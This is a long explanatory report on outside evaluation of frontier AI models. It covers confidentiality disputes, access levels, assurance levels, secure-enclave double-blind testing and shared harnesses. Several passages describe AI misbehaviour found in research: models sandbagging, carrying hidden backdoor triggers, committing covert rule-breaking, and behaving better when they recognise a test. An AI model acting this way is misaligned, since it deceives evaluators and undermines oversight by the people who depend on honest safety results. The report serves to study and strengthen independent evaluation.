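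There is less evidence that this concern has blocked safety testing. OpenAI and Anthropic published their 2025 results openly, but they had tested models already on sale, so the results revealed little about future plans. The problem would be greater under Musk's proposal to let rivals test models before release. Developers can reduce it by reporting separately to a neutral tester, as the four companies did with METR, provided the tester doesn't pass sensitive information between them. A legal duty to undergo testing would also help, because rivals would not need to agree among themselves to be tested.

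### Staff time and internal code

Developers write test software for their own engineers. The code may depend on internal servers, private models and undocumented practices, so someone has to remove confidential details and explain the rest before outsiders can use it. According to the Forum, replicating a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules. The Forum also says that some infrastructure cannot be shared securely.

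The Hugging Face investigation shows some of the effort involved. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. OpenAI's staff answered questions and collected data during what METR called an unusually busy period. The evaluators then had to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

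The $400,000 in API credits is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The time of engineers who understand the system probably costs more, especially just before a release. This can justify a delay or a limit on the number of evaluators, but it is a weak reason to refuse them all. Common software would reduce the cost, because a developer could adapt its systems once and reuse the work.

### Control over unflattering findings

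In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication and were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed by 8 October.

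Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

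How much a developer can withhold depends largely on what counts as confidential. In both the Hugging Face investigation and METR's study of research speed, the developer had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company, including the failures. Apollo's later agreement with OpenAI is more specific. It lets OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential evidence, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

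Redaction rights have not prevented evaluators from publishing criticism. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the company had relied on a weak staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

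Pressure can also affect what evaluators write, even when nothing is redacted. METR acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had affected its judgement in drafting and editing the Hugging Face report, though it stood by its conclusions. Unlike a marked redaction, a sentence softened to preserve a relationship is not visible to readers as a change.

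A short delay before publication is easier to defend. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use. A fixed deadline would prevent the developer from using the delay to block publication altogether.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

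On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026). Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang had all worked on safety or alignment, and they disputed the company's explanation.

Balesni and Korbak linked their dismissals to their contact with evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a story by NPR. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Korbak, the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR but had given him no details and put nothing in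 writing. Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email, to which she still had access from earlier work.

OpenAI told NPR that the three safety researchers it fired had all broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It later described "a significant breach of trust" and denied firing anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. METR declined to comment.

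OpenAI has not published the evidence that would settle the dispute. The two accounts may partly overlap, since an employee could believe that talking to METR was part of the job while a manager considered it a leak. In an open letter, the three fired researchers urged OpenAI not to use the firings as a pretext for abandoning outside evaluators, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, so it did not end that relationship. The letter also warned that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which could happen whichever account is right.

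Written rules about who may discuss what would reduce the danger of an honest mistake. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo has such rules, but they are restrictive. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI said that assessors could ask to speak to more people, but an employee with a serious concern may not want the company to know about the conversation.

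### Why neither developer wants to go first

Two developers can both want more scrutiny of their industry and still withhold their evidence. Suppose that disclosure costs a developer 1 point in lost secrets, bad publicity and staff time. It brings the other developer 3 points, because that company learns from the evidence and benefits if better checking prevents an accident that would damage the whole industry. The numbers are invented, but they produce these payoffs:

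| | B discloses | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | A: 2, B: 2 | A: −1, B: 3 |
| A withholds | A: 3, B: −1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B discloses, A gets 3 points by withholding and only 2 by disclosing. If B withholds, A gets 0 by withholding and loses a point by disclosing. Whatever B does, A does better by withholding, and the same is true for B. So both withhold and get 0, though each would get 2 if both disclosed.

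A shared requirement changes the outcome if the expected penalty for withholding evidence is greater than the 1 point a developer loses by disclosing it. With a fine of 5 points, inspectors would need more than a 20% chance of catching a developer that withheld evidence. The rule must also cover both companies, because if it covers only A, A discloses and loses a point while B gains 3. And it must specify which evidence to disclose, or each developer could comply without losing anything by providing a summary from which outsiders would learn very little.

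The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI executives signed in September 2026, falls short of such a requirement. President Trump called it "morally binding". It includes independent evaluation, but Reuters reported that it did not specify how to conduct the reviews.

Developers may disclose without a penalty if customers, investors or the public reward them enough for it. Public pressure quickly produced a promise from OpenAI, but the company then gave narrower access than it had promised. In September, after Anthropic had announced a similar plan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". The founder of one AI safety group told NPR that under the November agreements, none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce, one of the four evaluators, said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*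 that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

Confidentiality can also reduce what A loses by sharing. If A gives its evidence to an evaluator bound by contract to protect it, B learns fewer secrets and that loss might fall from 1 point to 0.2. A much smaller penalty or reward would then be enough to persuade A to share.

### What a developer can keep from a bound evaluator

Most of the reasons for withholding evidence are much stronger against publication than against disclosure to a bound evaluator:

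| Reason | Does it justify withholding from the public? | Does it justify withholding from a bound evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Yes, especially methods | Rarely |
| Theft of weights | Yes | Only copies of the weights |
| Distillation | Yes, for large sets of outputs | No, if the contract limits their use |
| Dangerous content | Yes | No, if the evaluator is secure |
| Spoiled tests | Yes, while the tests are in use | No |
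| Lawsuits | Only legal advice | Only legal advice |
| Competition law | Only plans useful to rivals | No, if the evaluator keeps them from rivals |
| Staff time | Sometimes | Only to limit or delay the work |
| Unflattering findings | No | No |

Developers already share some evidence with outside evaluators that they withhold from the public. Anthropic, for example, gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published a redacted version (METR, 2026). But Anthropic's October agreement with METR excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to Reuters. Customers have their own claim to privacy, and the case for protecting legal advice is clear.

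Keeping a model's architecture secret is harder to justify. The architecture is among a developer's most valuable secrets, but it can also affect safety. If a new design does more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read, evaluators are less likely to notice a harmful plan. They need to know whether the change makes the model harder to monitor, though they may not need every detail of the design.

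OpenAI's agreement with Transluce also covers models that the company uses internally but has not released. Transluce may test at least one of these models but may not publish results about it. Transluce gives its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can act on them, but customers and other developers will not know whether it should have acted.

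## How much access do evaluators need, and can it be given safely?

A developer that will show a bound evaluator more than it shows the public still has to decide how much more. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how developers can meet their duties under EU law, calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to fill this gap by separating access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed for testing.

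### Model access, information and time

Black-box access can include much more than a customer gets. An evaluator might see the model's raw reasoning, switch off the filters around it, or query a helpful-only version that wasn't trained to refuse. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals. It also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) and see the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) in its answer. White-box access gives the evaluator all the activations and the gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would affect its output. The developer can provide all this through a special interface without handing over a copy of the weights.

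An evaluator might want information about the training data, how the developer deploys the model, the safeguards and the developer's own test results. The developer can share each of these in more or less detail. For test results, the least it can offer is a yes-or-no statement. OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, attesting that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. A fuller disclosure would describe the methods and sample sizes, and the fullest would include complete reports and transcripts.

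The Code treats 20 working days as enough time for most evaluations. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A longer period can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model during testing, so that the version released differs from the one tested.

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels:

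| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with raw reasoning and unfiltered versions | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning and token probabilities | Adds internal test methods and deployment settings | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in ability |
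| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts | More than 20 working days | Releases that depend on the result |

They matched the levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. On this reading, the week allowed for Sonnet 4.5 fell short of even the lowest level. They thought developers could provide AL2, but knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They had only public information, so some private agreements may have allowed more access.

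### Which mistakes does more access prevent?

A false negative occurs when an evaluator misses a dangerous ability the model has. The simplest cause is a refusal, because a model that declines to write a working attack may be either unable or unwilling to write one. A helpful-only version lets the evaluator tell the difference. Raw reasoning can also help if it shows that the model worked out the answer and then withheld it.

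Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompting does not. This matters most if a model is sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), because training on good answers may restore its performance. The evaluator can then better estimate what a determined customer, or someone who steals the model, could make it do.

Token probabilities help evaluators measure rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular forbidden answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, since 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 0.95. An evaluator with token probabilities can multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens to get the figure of 1 in 10,000 directly. This method suits short, fixed answers but is less useful for a dangerous plan that the model could word in thousands of ways.

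Some faults are very hard to find from outside. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it receives a secret trigger, and an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to guess it. Charnock and colleagues argue that even the full training data would not make up for a lack of white-box access when looking for backdoors. In open models, white-box methods have uncovered hidden behaviour that ordinary prompting missed.

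False positives, where an evaluator overestimates a danger, depend more on how much information and time the evaluator has. The evaluator may have given the model a tool that the real product lacks, or mistaken a software error for misconduct. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in 2025, its unfamiliar tool format could make them look deceptive when they had only failed to call a tool. Such errors would be less likely if evaluators knew the model's normal configuration, and more time would let them repeat a test that gave a surprising result before reporting it.

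One kind of access can sometimes make up for a lack of another. An evaluator who can see token probabilities, for example, needs fewer samples to get firm results, and so needs less time. But full transcripts are of little use to an evaluator who has only a week and not enough time to read them.

### The case for white-box access

Many evaluators now worry that models behave better when they recognise a test. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that this makes black-box tests for deception unreliable. Apollo Research wrote the paper with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes independent auditing.

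In an experiment with OpenAI, Apollo edited the reasoning of the company's o3 model. When Apollo removed passages about whether o3 was being evaluated, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When it inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A test that o3 recognised would therefore have made it look safer than it was.

Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal that it recognises a test. Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs that the model recognised a test in 6.5% of cases where it did not say so. It said so in only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to this recognition in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

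Apollo Research wants evaluators to be able to fine-tune models and to have access to raw reasoning, activations, and versions with fewer safeguards. It also asks that if a developer's staff used a method to reach a safety conclusion, outside evaluators get equivalent access unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

The evidence supports some of these requests better than others. The o3 experiment required Apollo to edit the model's reasoning, which an ordinary API does not allow, but it did not require access to the model's activations. The Anthropic results are more relevant to white-box access, though harder to interpret. Nobody has an independent record of when a model recognised a test, so the 6.5% depends on how well the detector works. Suppressing an internal pattern can also disturb other behaviour. An evaluator could check for this by making an unrelated change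 of similar size and comparing the results. That check would also require white-box access.

The main objection to deeper access is security. Researchers have used token probabilities to work out the size of a model's internal layers, and activations and gradients would make it easier to reconstruct parts of the model. Deeper access also takes more staff time and increases the risk that evaluators carry ideas between developers. Charnock and colleagues think that restricted interfaces, temporary accounts and a dedicated contact person can deal with most of these problems. They also argue that the benefits of expanded access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. That argument is weak because companies have mostly volunteered for shallow access.

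Apollo leaves other researchers to work out the secure infrastructure, and it would benefit from deeper access. Its most persuasive demand is for parity. When Anthropic bases a safety claim on suppressing an internal pattern, an outsider with only a chat interface cannot check the claim, and Anthropic has already built the tool needed to check it.

### How much confidence can an audit give?

Deep access to one model reveals little about a company's other models or whether the company follows its own rules. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. These are easy to confuse with the access levels above, but the two scales do not match exactly. AAL-1, for example, includes some token-level data that Charnock and colleagues place in AL2.

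| Level | Typical work | What an auditor might conclude | What could still escape notice | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months of API tests on one system, with a few documents and interviews | Three weeks of tests found no reliable help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to elicit, undisclosed systems | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of grey-box tests, internal records and wider interviews | The company's test results are reproducible and it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
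| AAL-3, high | Years of monitoring, with white-box access to every model | The company has not hidden a training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and records by independent teams | The company kept to its limits even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

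In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice. The best outside assessments examined one system for a few weeks and relied on the company's statements for most of the rest. At AAL-2, the auditor checks those statements, for instance by rerunning some internal tests and comparing release records with the written policy. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of 2026 if companies invested in standard methods and protection for their secrets.

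Some later work has features of AAL-2. METR and Redwood Research studied internal transcripts at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face attack, and Apollo's November agreement covers training data. But the investigation at OpenAI covered only one incident, and the investigators relied on OpenAI to provide complete records.

AAL-3 is much harder because the auditor must rule out things the company has not mentioned. One approach is compute accounting, which tracks what a company's chips were doing. If the chips could have done 100 units of work in a year and the records account for 97, a hidden training run could have used at most 3. This works only if the auditor knows about all the chips and can trust the records. The tools for proving what a training run did are also still immature.

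At AAL-4 the auditor must assume that the company may have tampered with the chips and the records too. Brundage and colleagues suggest surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and taking sample chips apart, for uses as demanding as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. Their estimates of early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon, and they called both dates uncertain.

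### Which kinds of access are most dangerous?

Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, drew on 39 experts to rate the security risks of each kind of access. They considered write access to the model's internals the most dangerous. Someone who can change the weights or safety controls could insert a backdoor that affects every later user. Read access to the weights carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Ordinary queries are less dangerous overall, but they can help an attacker find jailbreaks or copy the model by distillation.

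These ratings rest largely on expert judgement, because companies publish little about security incidents and some of the threats are hypothetical. In one well-documented case, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a good reason not to send out copies of the weights, but it is weaker evidence about the risk of letting evaluators inspect a model on the developer's own machines.

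Fine-tuning counts as write access in this scheme, but Charnock and colleagues include it in the level of access they consider achievable now. The two positions are compatible if the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer deletes it afterwards, because a harmful change would then never reach customers.

Ordinary security failures affect every kind of access. An attacker can steal an evaluator's password or use an account that should have expired. Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar protections, including hardware security keys, automatic expiry dates and a checklist for ending access.

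### Reading rooms, staged disclosure and remote code

The simplest way to protect a secret document is to let the evaluator read it without taking it away, in a supervised room and on a monitored computer that the developer can provide. Brundage and colleagues compare this with company mergers, where a "clean team" sees a rival's confidential records but takes no part in decisions where they could be misused. An evaluator could likewise have two of its staff study a model's architecture and tell their colleagues only what it means for safety.

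A reading room is less suitable for secret tests, because a developer that supervises the computer may see the questions. A reading room also can't stop evaluators from remembering what they read.

With staged disclosure, the developer starts with a summary and releases more detail when the evaluator has a specific reason to ask. It might first state that its internal tests found no conflicting results, then provide the methods, and finally share the transcripts behind a doubtful score. This limits how much the developer reveals, but the evaluator has to know enough to ask the right question. An agreement could reduce this problem by letting the evaluator pick some records at random.

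Remote execution lets an evaluator analyse data without receiving it. The evaluator writes code using an imitation of the data. The owner reviews the code, runs it on the real data and returns the agreed result. OpenMined, a non-profit, makes PySyft, free software for doing this. EleutherAI, a research group, used it with OpenMined to show that outsiders could investigate a language model's non-public training data. The UK government's page on *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* describes similar work on the algorithms of online platforms. However, the owner sees the evaluator's code, so the evaluator can't keep a test secret from them.

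### A secret test on a secret model

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators, like developers, need privacy, for example to keep test questions out of training data. A developer can promise not to record the questions, but the evaluator cannot easily verify this. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite evidence that test data had leaked into the training of about half of 31 models.

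A secure enclave can protect both the developer and the evaluator. It is a part of a computer that encrypts its own memory, so even the owner of the machine cannot read it. The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign reports about the software it is running. A report identifies the software by its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters it.

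Suppose an evaluator wants to put 500 secret questions to a developer's secret model. Combining the protocol of Trask and colleagues with that of Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, the test would run as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the code that will run the test and on what may leave the enclave. Here it is one number, the percentage of harmful answers.
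2. One of them rents a suitable machine and starts the enclave, which creates a new pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a file, but only the private key, which stays inside the enclave, can unlock it.
3. The chip signs a report containing the public key and the hashes of the enclave's software. Both sides check that the signature belongs to a genuine chip, that the report is new and that the hashes match the agreed code. If the code is open, they can build it themselves and compare the hashes.
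4. The developer encrypts its weights for the enclave and uploads them. The evaluator does the same with its questions and grading instructions.
5. The enclave decrypts both, puts the questions to the model and grades the answers. A sandbox, or isolated area, prevents the model's code and the test's code from interfering with the rest of the enclave.
6. If 12 answers are harmful, the enclave releases the score of 2.4% with a signed certificate. The certificate contains the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The enclave then shuts down and its keys disappear.

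The evaluator tests the model without receiving its weights or showing the developer the questions. Readers can use the certificate to confirm that the score came from that exact model and test.

Releasing only a score makes mistakes harder to find. In 2025, OpenAI discovered its grader's errors by reading Claude's answers, which it could not have done with only a score. The two sides can instead agree to release the answers to the evaluator alone.

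The check in step 3 assumes that both sides can read all the code that will run, but a developer may also want to hide the program that operates its model. Trask and colleagues suggest breaking that program into basic operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, whose code is public. The developer can hide how the program combines these operations, while a checking tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved ones. None of the approved operations can send data out, so the hidden code can't leak the questions.

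### Have enclaves worked in practice?

The first trials were small. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a 2024 test by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute on Nvidia H100 chips. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Claude, and five rows of a public biology dataset. The software worked, but it wasn't protecting any real secrets.

Schnabl and colleagues measured the costs in 2025, using a compressed version of the open model Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three public tests. Their enclave ran on ordinary processors, not the graphics chips (GPUs) that developers normally use, and this made it very slow:

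| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Processor with enclave | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Processor without enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

Using the enclave made running on a CPU 2.2 times as expensive, mainly because it required renting a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues put the cost with the enclave at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but by their own prices, that figure is for a CPU without an enclave. With the enclave, the cost is about 48 times that of a GPU. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU, and they thought a version on suitable GPUs could reduce the ratio to as little as five.

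In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first test in which the developer and the evaluators kept secrets from each other. AVERI tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety test run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions covered topics such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers. AVERI's staff judged the answers from their own test.

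Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or OpenMined, put the extra computing cost at under 5%, but they took this figure from a 2023 Nvidia article and did not measure it in the pilot. Even so, computing is plausibly no longer the main expense. In their experience, the bottleneck was the human work of reaching legal agreements and reviewing code.

The privacy protection also had gaps. Google could not rebuild the model's software from public operations in the time available, so some of the code remained closed to inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. An enclave is supposed to protect users from the company that owns the machine. Here that company was Google, which had also developed the model and whose own services signed and verified the enclave's reports. AVERI therefore still had to place some trust in the company from which it wanted to hide its questions. *Piloting the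 world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the arrangement as eliminating the compromise between exposing the questions and exposing the weights, but it would be more accurate to say that the arrangement reduced it.

Enclaves can also contain ordinary software faults. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review of the enclaves Meta built to process private WhatsApp messages with AI. The reviewers found 28 issues, including eight that might have let an attacker bypass the privacy protections. Meta's use of enclaves suggests that they can work in a large product, but these issues suggest that evaluators should have someone independent inspect an enclave before they trust it.

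The US government is exploring the method too. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. NIST, the centre's parent agency, expects the work to inform voluntary standards.

Purely mathematical methods could reduce the need to trust a chip maker. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists several that OpenMined's tools can draw on, including zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. But Schnabl and colleagues note that, for running language models, such proofs are orders of magnitude slower than enclaves.

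### What a certified score leaves open

A certificate shows that a particular model got a particular score, but not that customers are using that model. A developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a different one.

Schnabl and colleagues close this gap by running the public service in an enclave as well. Before answering any customer, the enclave compares the loaded model's hash with the one on the certificate and stops if they differ. Each answer then comes with a signed record linking it to the tested model. A developer would have to run its whole service this way, which is a much bigger commitment than running one test. Brundage and colleagues suggest a less demanding check for AAL-2, in which the auditor compares statistical patterns in the answers of the tested and public models. This could expose a crude substitution, but it is weaker evidence than a matching hash.

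Two products can share the same weights but differ in the software around them, as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 do. A useful certificate would therefore cover the system prompt, filters and scaffold as well as the weights.

Schnabl and colleagues had to compress their model to fit it in the enclave. Their system can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. On a general knowledge test, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% and the full model on a GPU scored 58.9%, though other settings also differed.

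An enclave also cannot make a poor test informative. If the questions are too easy, or the model recognises that it is being tested, the certificate will accurately record a misleading score. A developer could also test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a study in which one leading developer had tried 27 private versions on a public leaderboard. A public log would help only if the rules required it to include every test, including the failures.

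All these guarantees depend on the chip maker. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the same test on several makers' hardware, which makes results harder to forge but leaks more likely. Suppose each of three makers' enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being broken. The chance that an attacker could forge a result on all three is 0.05³, or about 0.01%. But a break in any one of them could leak the weights or the questions, and the chance of at least one break is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, compared with 5% for a single enclave.

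### Could one secure set-up serve several developers?

The Gemini pilots involved one developer and two evaluators. The same approach could work with one evaluator and several developers. The evaluator would load its secret test into a new enclave for each model, and each developer would add its own weights. Matching hashes on the certificates would show that every model was tested with the same questions and grader. No developer would see a rival's weights or the test itself, and the evaluator would learn little about how any model worked. This would ease the concern that a shared auditor might carry secrets from one company to another.

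Developers could disagree about who should host the enclave. OpenAI might not want to load its weights onto Google's machines if Google also verified the enclave. In PySyft's design, the party that starts the enclave gets no special power except to switch it off, but the other parties must still trust the owner of the hardware. Each developer could use a different cloud company, as long as the evaluator could check all the certificates in the same way.

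Larger models would also need more hardware. The Gemini pilot used a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 such chips, not counting working memory. Trask and colleagues have not yet extended their system to clusters of machines. Testing agents would add tools and simulated networks, so both sides would have more code to review.

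White-box tests are the hardest to share. A detector trained on one model's activations generally will not work on another's, and the evaluator may need to know something about the architecture to build a new one. A shared enclave is therefore more practical for common question-and-answer tests. Evaluators would still have to arrange inspections of a model's internals with each developer separately.

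## What software and formats let one test run on many developers' models?

A secure enclave can keep a shared test secret, but the evaluator also needs software, called a harness, that can run the test on every developer's model. Each developer's API has its own format for messages, tools and settings. The evaluator writes the test once, and the harness uses an adapter for each API to translate it into that API's format.

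The UK's AI Security Institute released a free, open-source harness called Inspect in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, a non-profit that builds evaluation tools. Inspect has adapters for more than 20 model providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and comes with over 200 ready-made evaluations.

### The parts of a shared harness

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide gives the example of a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text, the flag, on a Linux computer. The dataset contains the challenges and the correct flags. The solver is whatever produces an answer, in this case a simple agent that reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Its tools let the model run shell commands and Python code in a sandbox, which protects the evaluator's own machine. The scorer passes the model if the flag appears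 in its submitted answer. Inspect saves the messages, tool calls and scores in a log, which the evaluator can read step by step.

In Inspect, an evaluator can test another developer's model by changing the model's name in the command. The evaluator can also replace the plain scaffold with a developer's own product, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI. Evaluators can therefore use either setup that Lee and Brumley compared on ExploitBench, the same plain scaffold for every model or the scaffold each developer designed.

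*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) lists Inspect, EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness and Stanford University's HELM as three widely used harnesses. EleutherAI's harness is mainly for academic question sets. Many of its tasks compare the probabilities a model assigns to each possible answer, which works well for open models but not for GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI's API does not provide Astra's token probabilities. HELM runs a fixed set of benchmarks and publishes the individual answers as well as the averages, so other researchers can check them. Inspect is better suited to testing agents.

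There is clearer evidence of who uses these harnesses outside the leading developers. The UK institute requires Inspect for one of its own collections of tests. Hugging Face's Community Evals programme uses Inspect's format to describe how to run a benchmark, according to EvalEval, the research coalition behind Every Eval Ever. Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing transcripts, can import Inspect logs. Researchers who compress models use EleutherAI's harness to measure how much performance the models lose.

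Anthropic is the clearest case of a developer using Inspect. It has used an auditing tool called Petri on every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the current public version of Petri runs on Inspect, though Anthropic's staff may use a different version internally. OpenAI ran ExploitBench on its own infrastructure. An Inspect adapter for a developer's models is not evidence that the developer uses Inspect, because anyone can write one from the API's public documentation.

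### One task through two adapters

Suppose an evaluator gives the same capture-the-flag challenge to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1:

1. Inspect prepares the instructions, the challenge and a description of each tool, with its name, purpose and arguments.
2. The OpenAI adapter puts these into the format of OpenAI's API, and the Anthropic adapter puts them into Anthropic's. The wording of the challenge stays the same.
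3. Each model asks to run a shell command, perhaps a search for files with "flag" in their names. The two APIs return this request in different structures, which the adapters convert into the same kind of record.
4. Inspect runs the command in the sandbox, and the adapter returns the output to the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit, such as 30 messages. The same scorer then checks both answers.

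The adapters translate ordinary messages, tool definitions and tool results cleanly. They should avoid most of the errors OpenAI's models made in 2025 with Anthropic's text-only format, because they use each API's own channel for tool requests.

Hidden reasoning is harder to handle with shared tools. OpenAI encrypts Astra's reasoning before sending it. Inspect returns it on the next turn so the model can continue from where it stopped, which Anthropic's tools could not do in 2025. But the evaluator can't read it and can at most request a summary, so a test that depends on reading the reasoning still needs special access from OpenAI.

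Some message labels are also specific to one API. OpenAI's API can label a message as either commentary or a final answer, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Model Providers* guide. Inspect keeps these labels when OpenAI supplies them, but if the evaluator writes part of the conversation by hand, Inspect adds the missing labels only on request.

### What the adapters cannot make equal

Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. Inspect offers one scale for this and converts it for each developer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Reasoning* page shows how the same setting can have different effects:

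| Setting in Inspect | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Low | High |
| Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Max | Max | Max | High | Max |
| Not set | Medium | High | Medium | High |

An evaluator who keeps the default effort settings compares Astra at medium effort with Fable 5.1 at high effort. Even if both are set to "medium", they may not use the same amount of computing. It would be fairer to test each model at several effort levels and plot its score against the tokens it used or the cost.

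The evaluator also has little control over randomness. Researchers often fix a model's "temperature", which controls how much its answers vary, but Astra's API and the latest version of Anthropic's reject this setting. The evaluator can only find out how much scores vary by running the test repeatedly.

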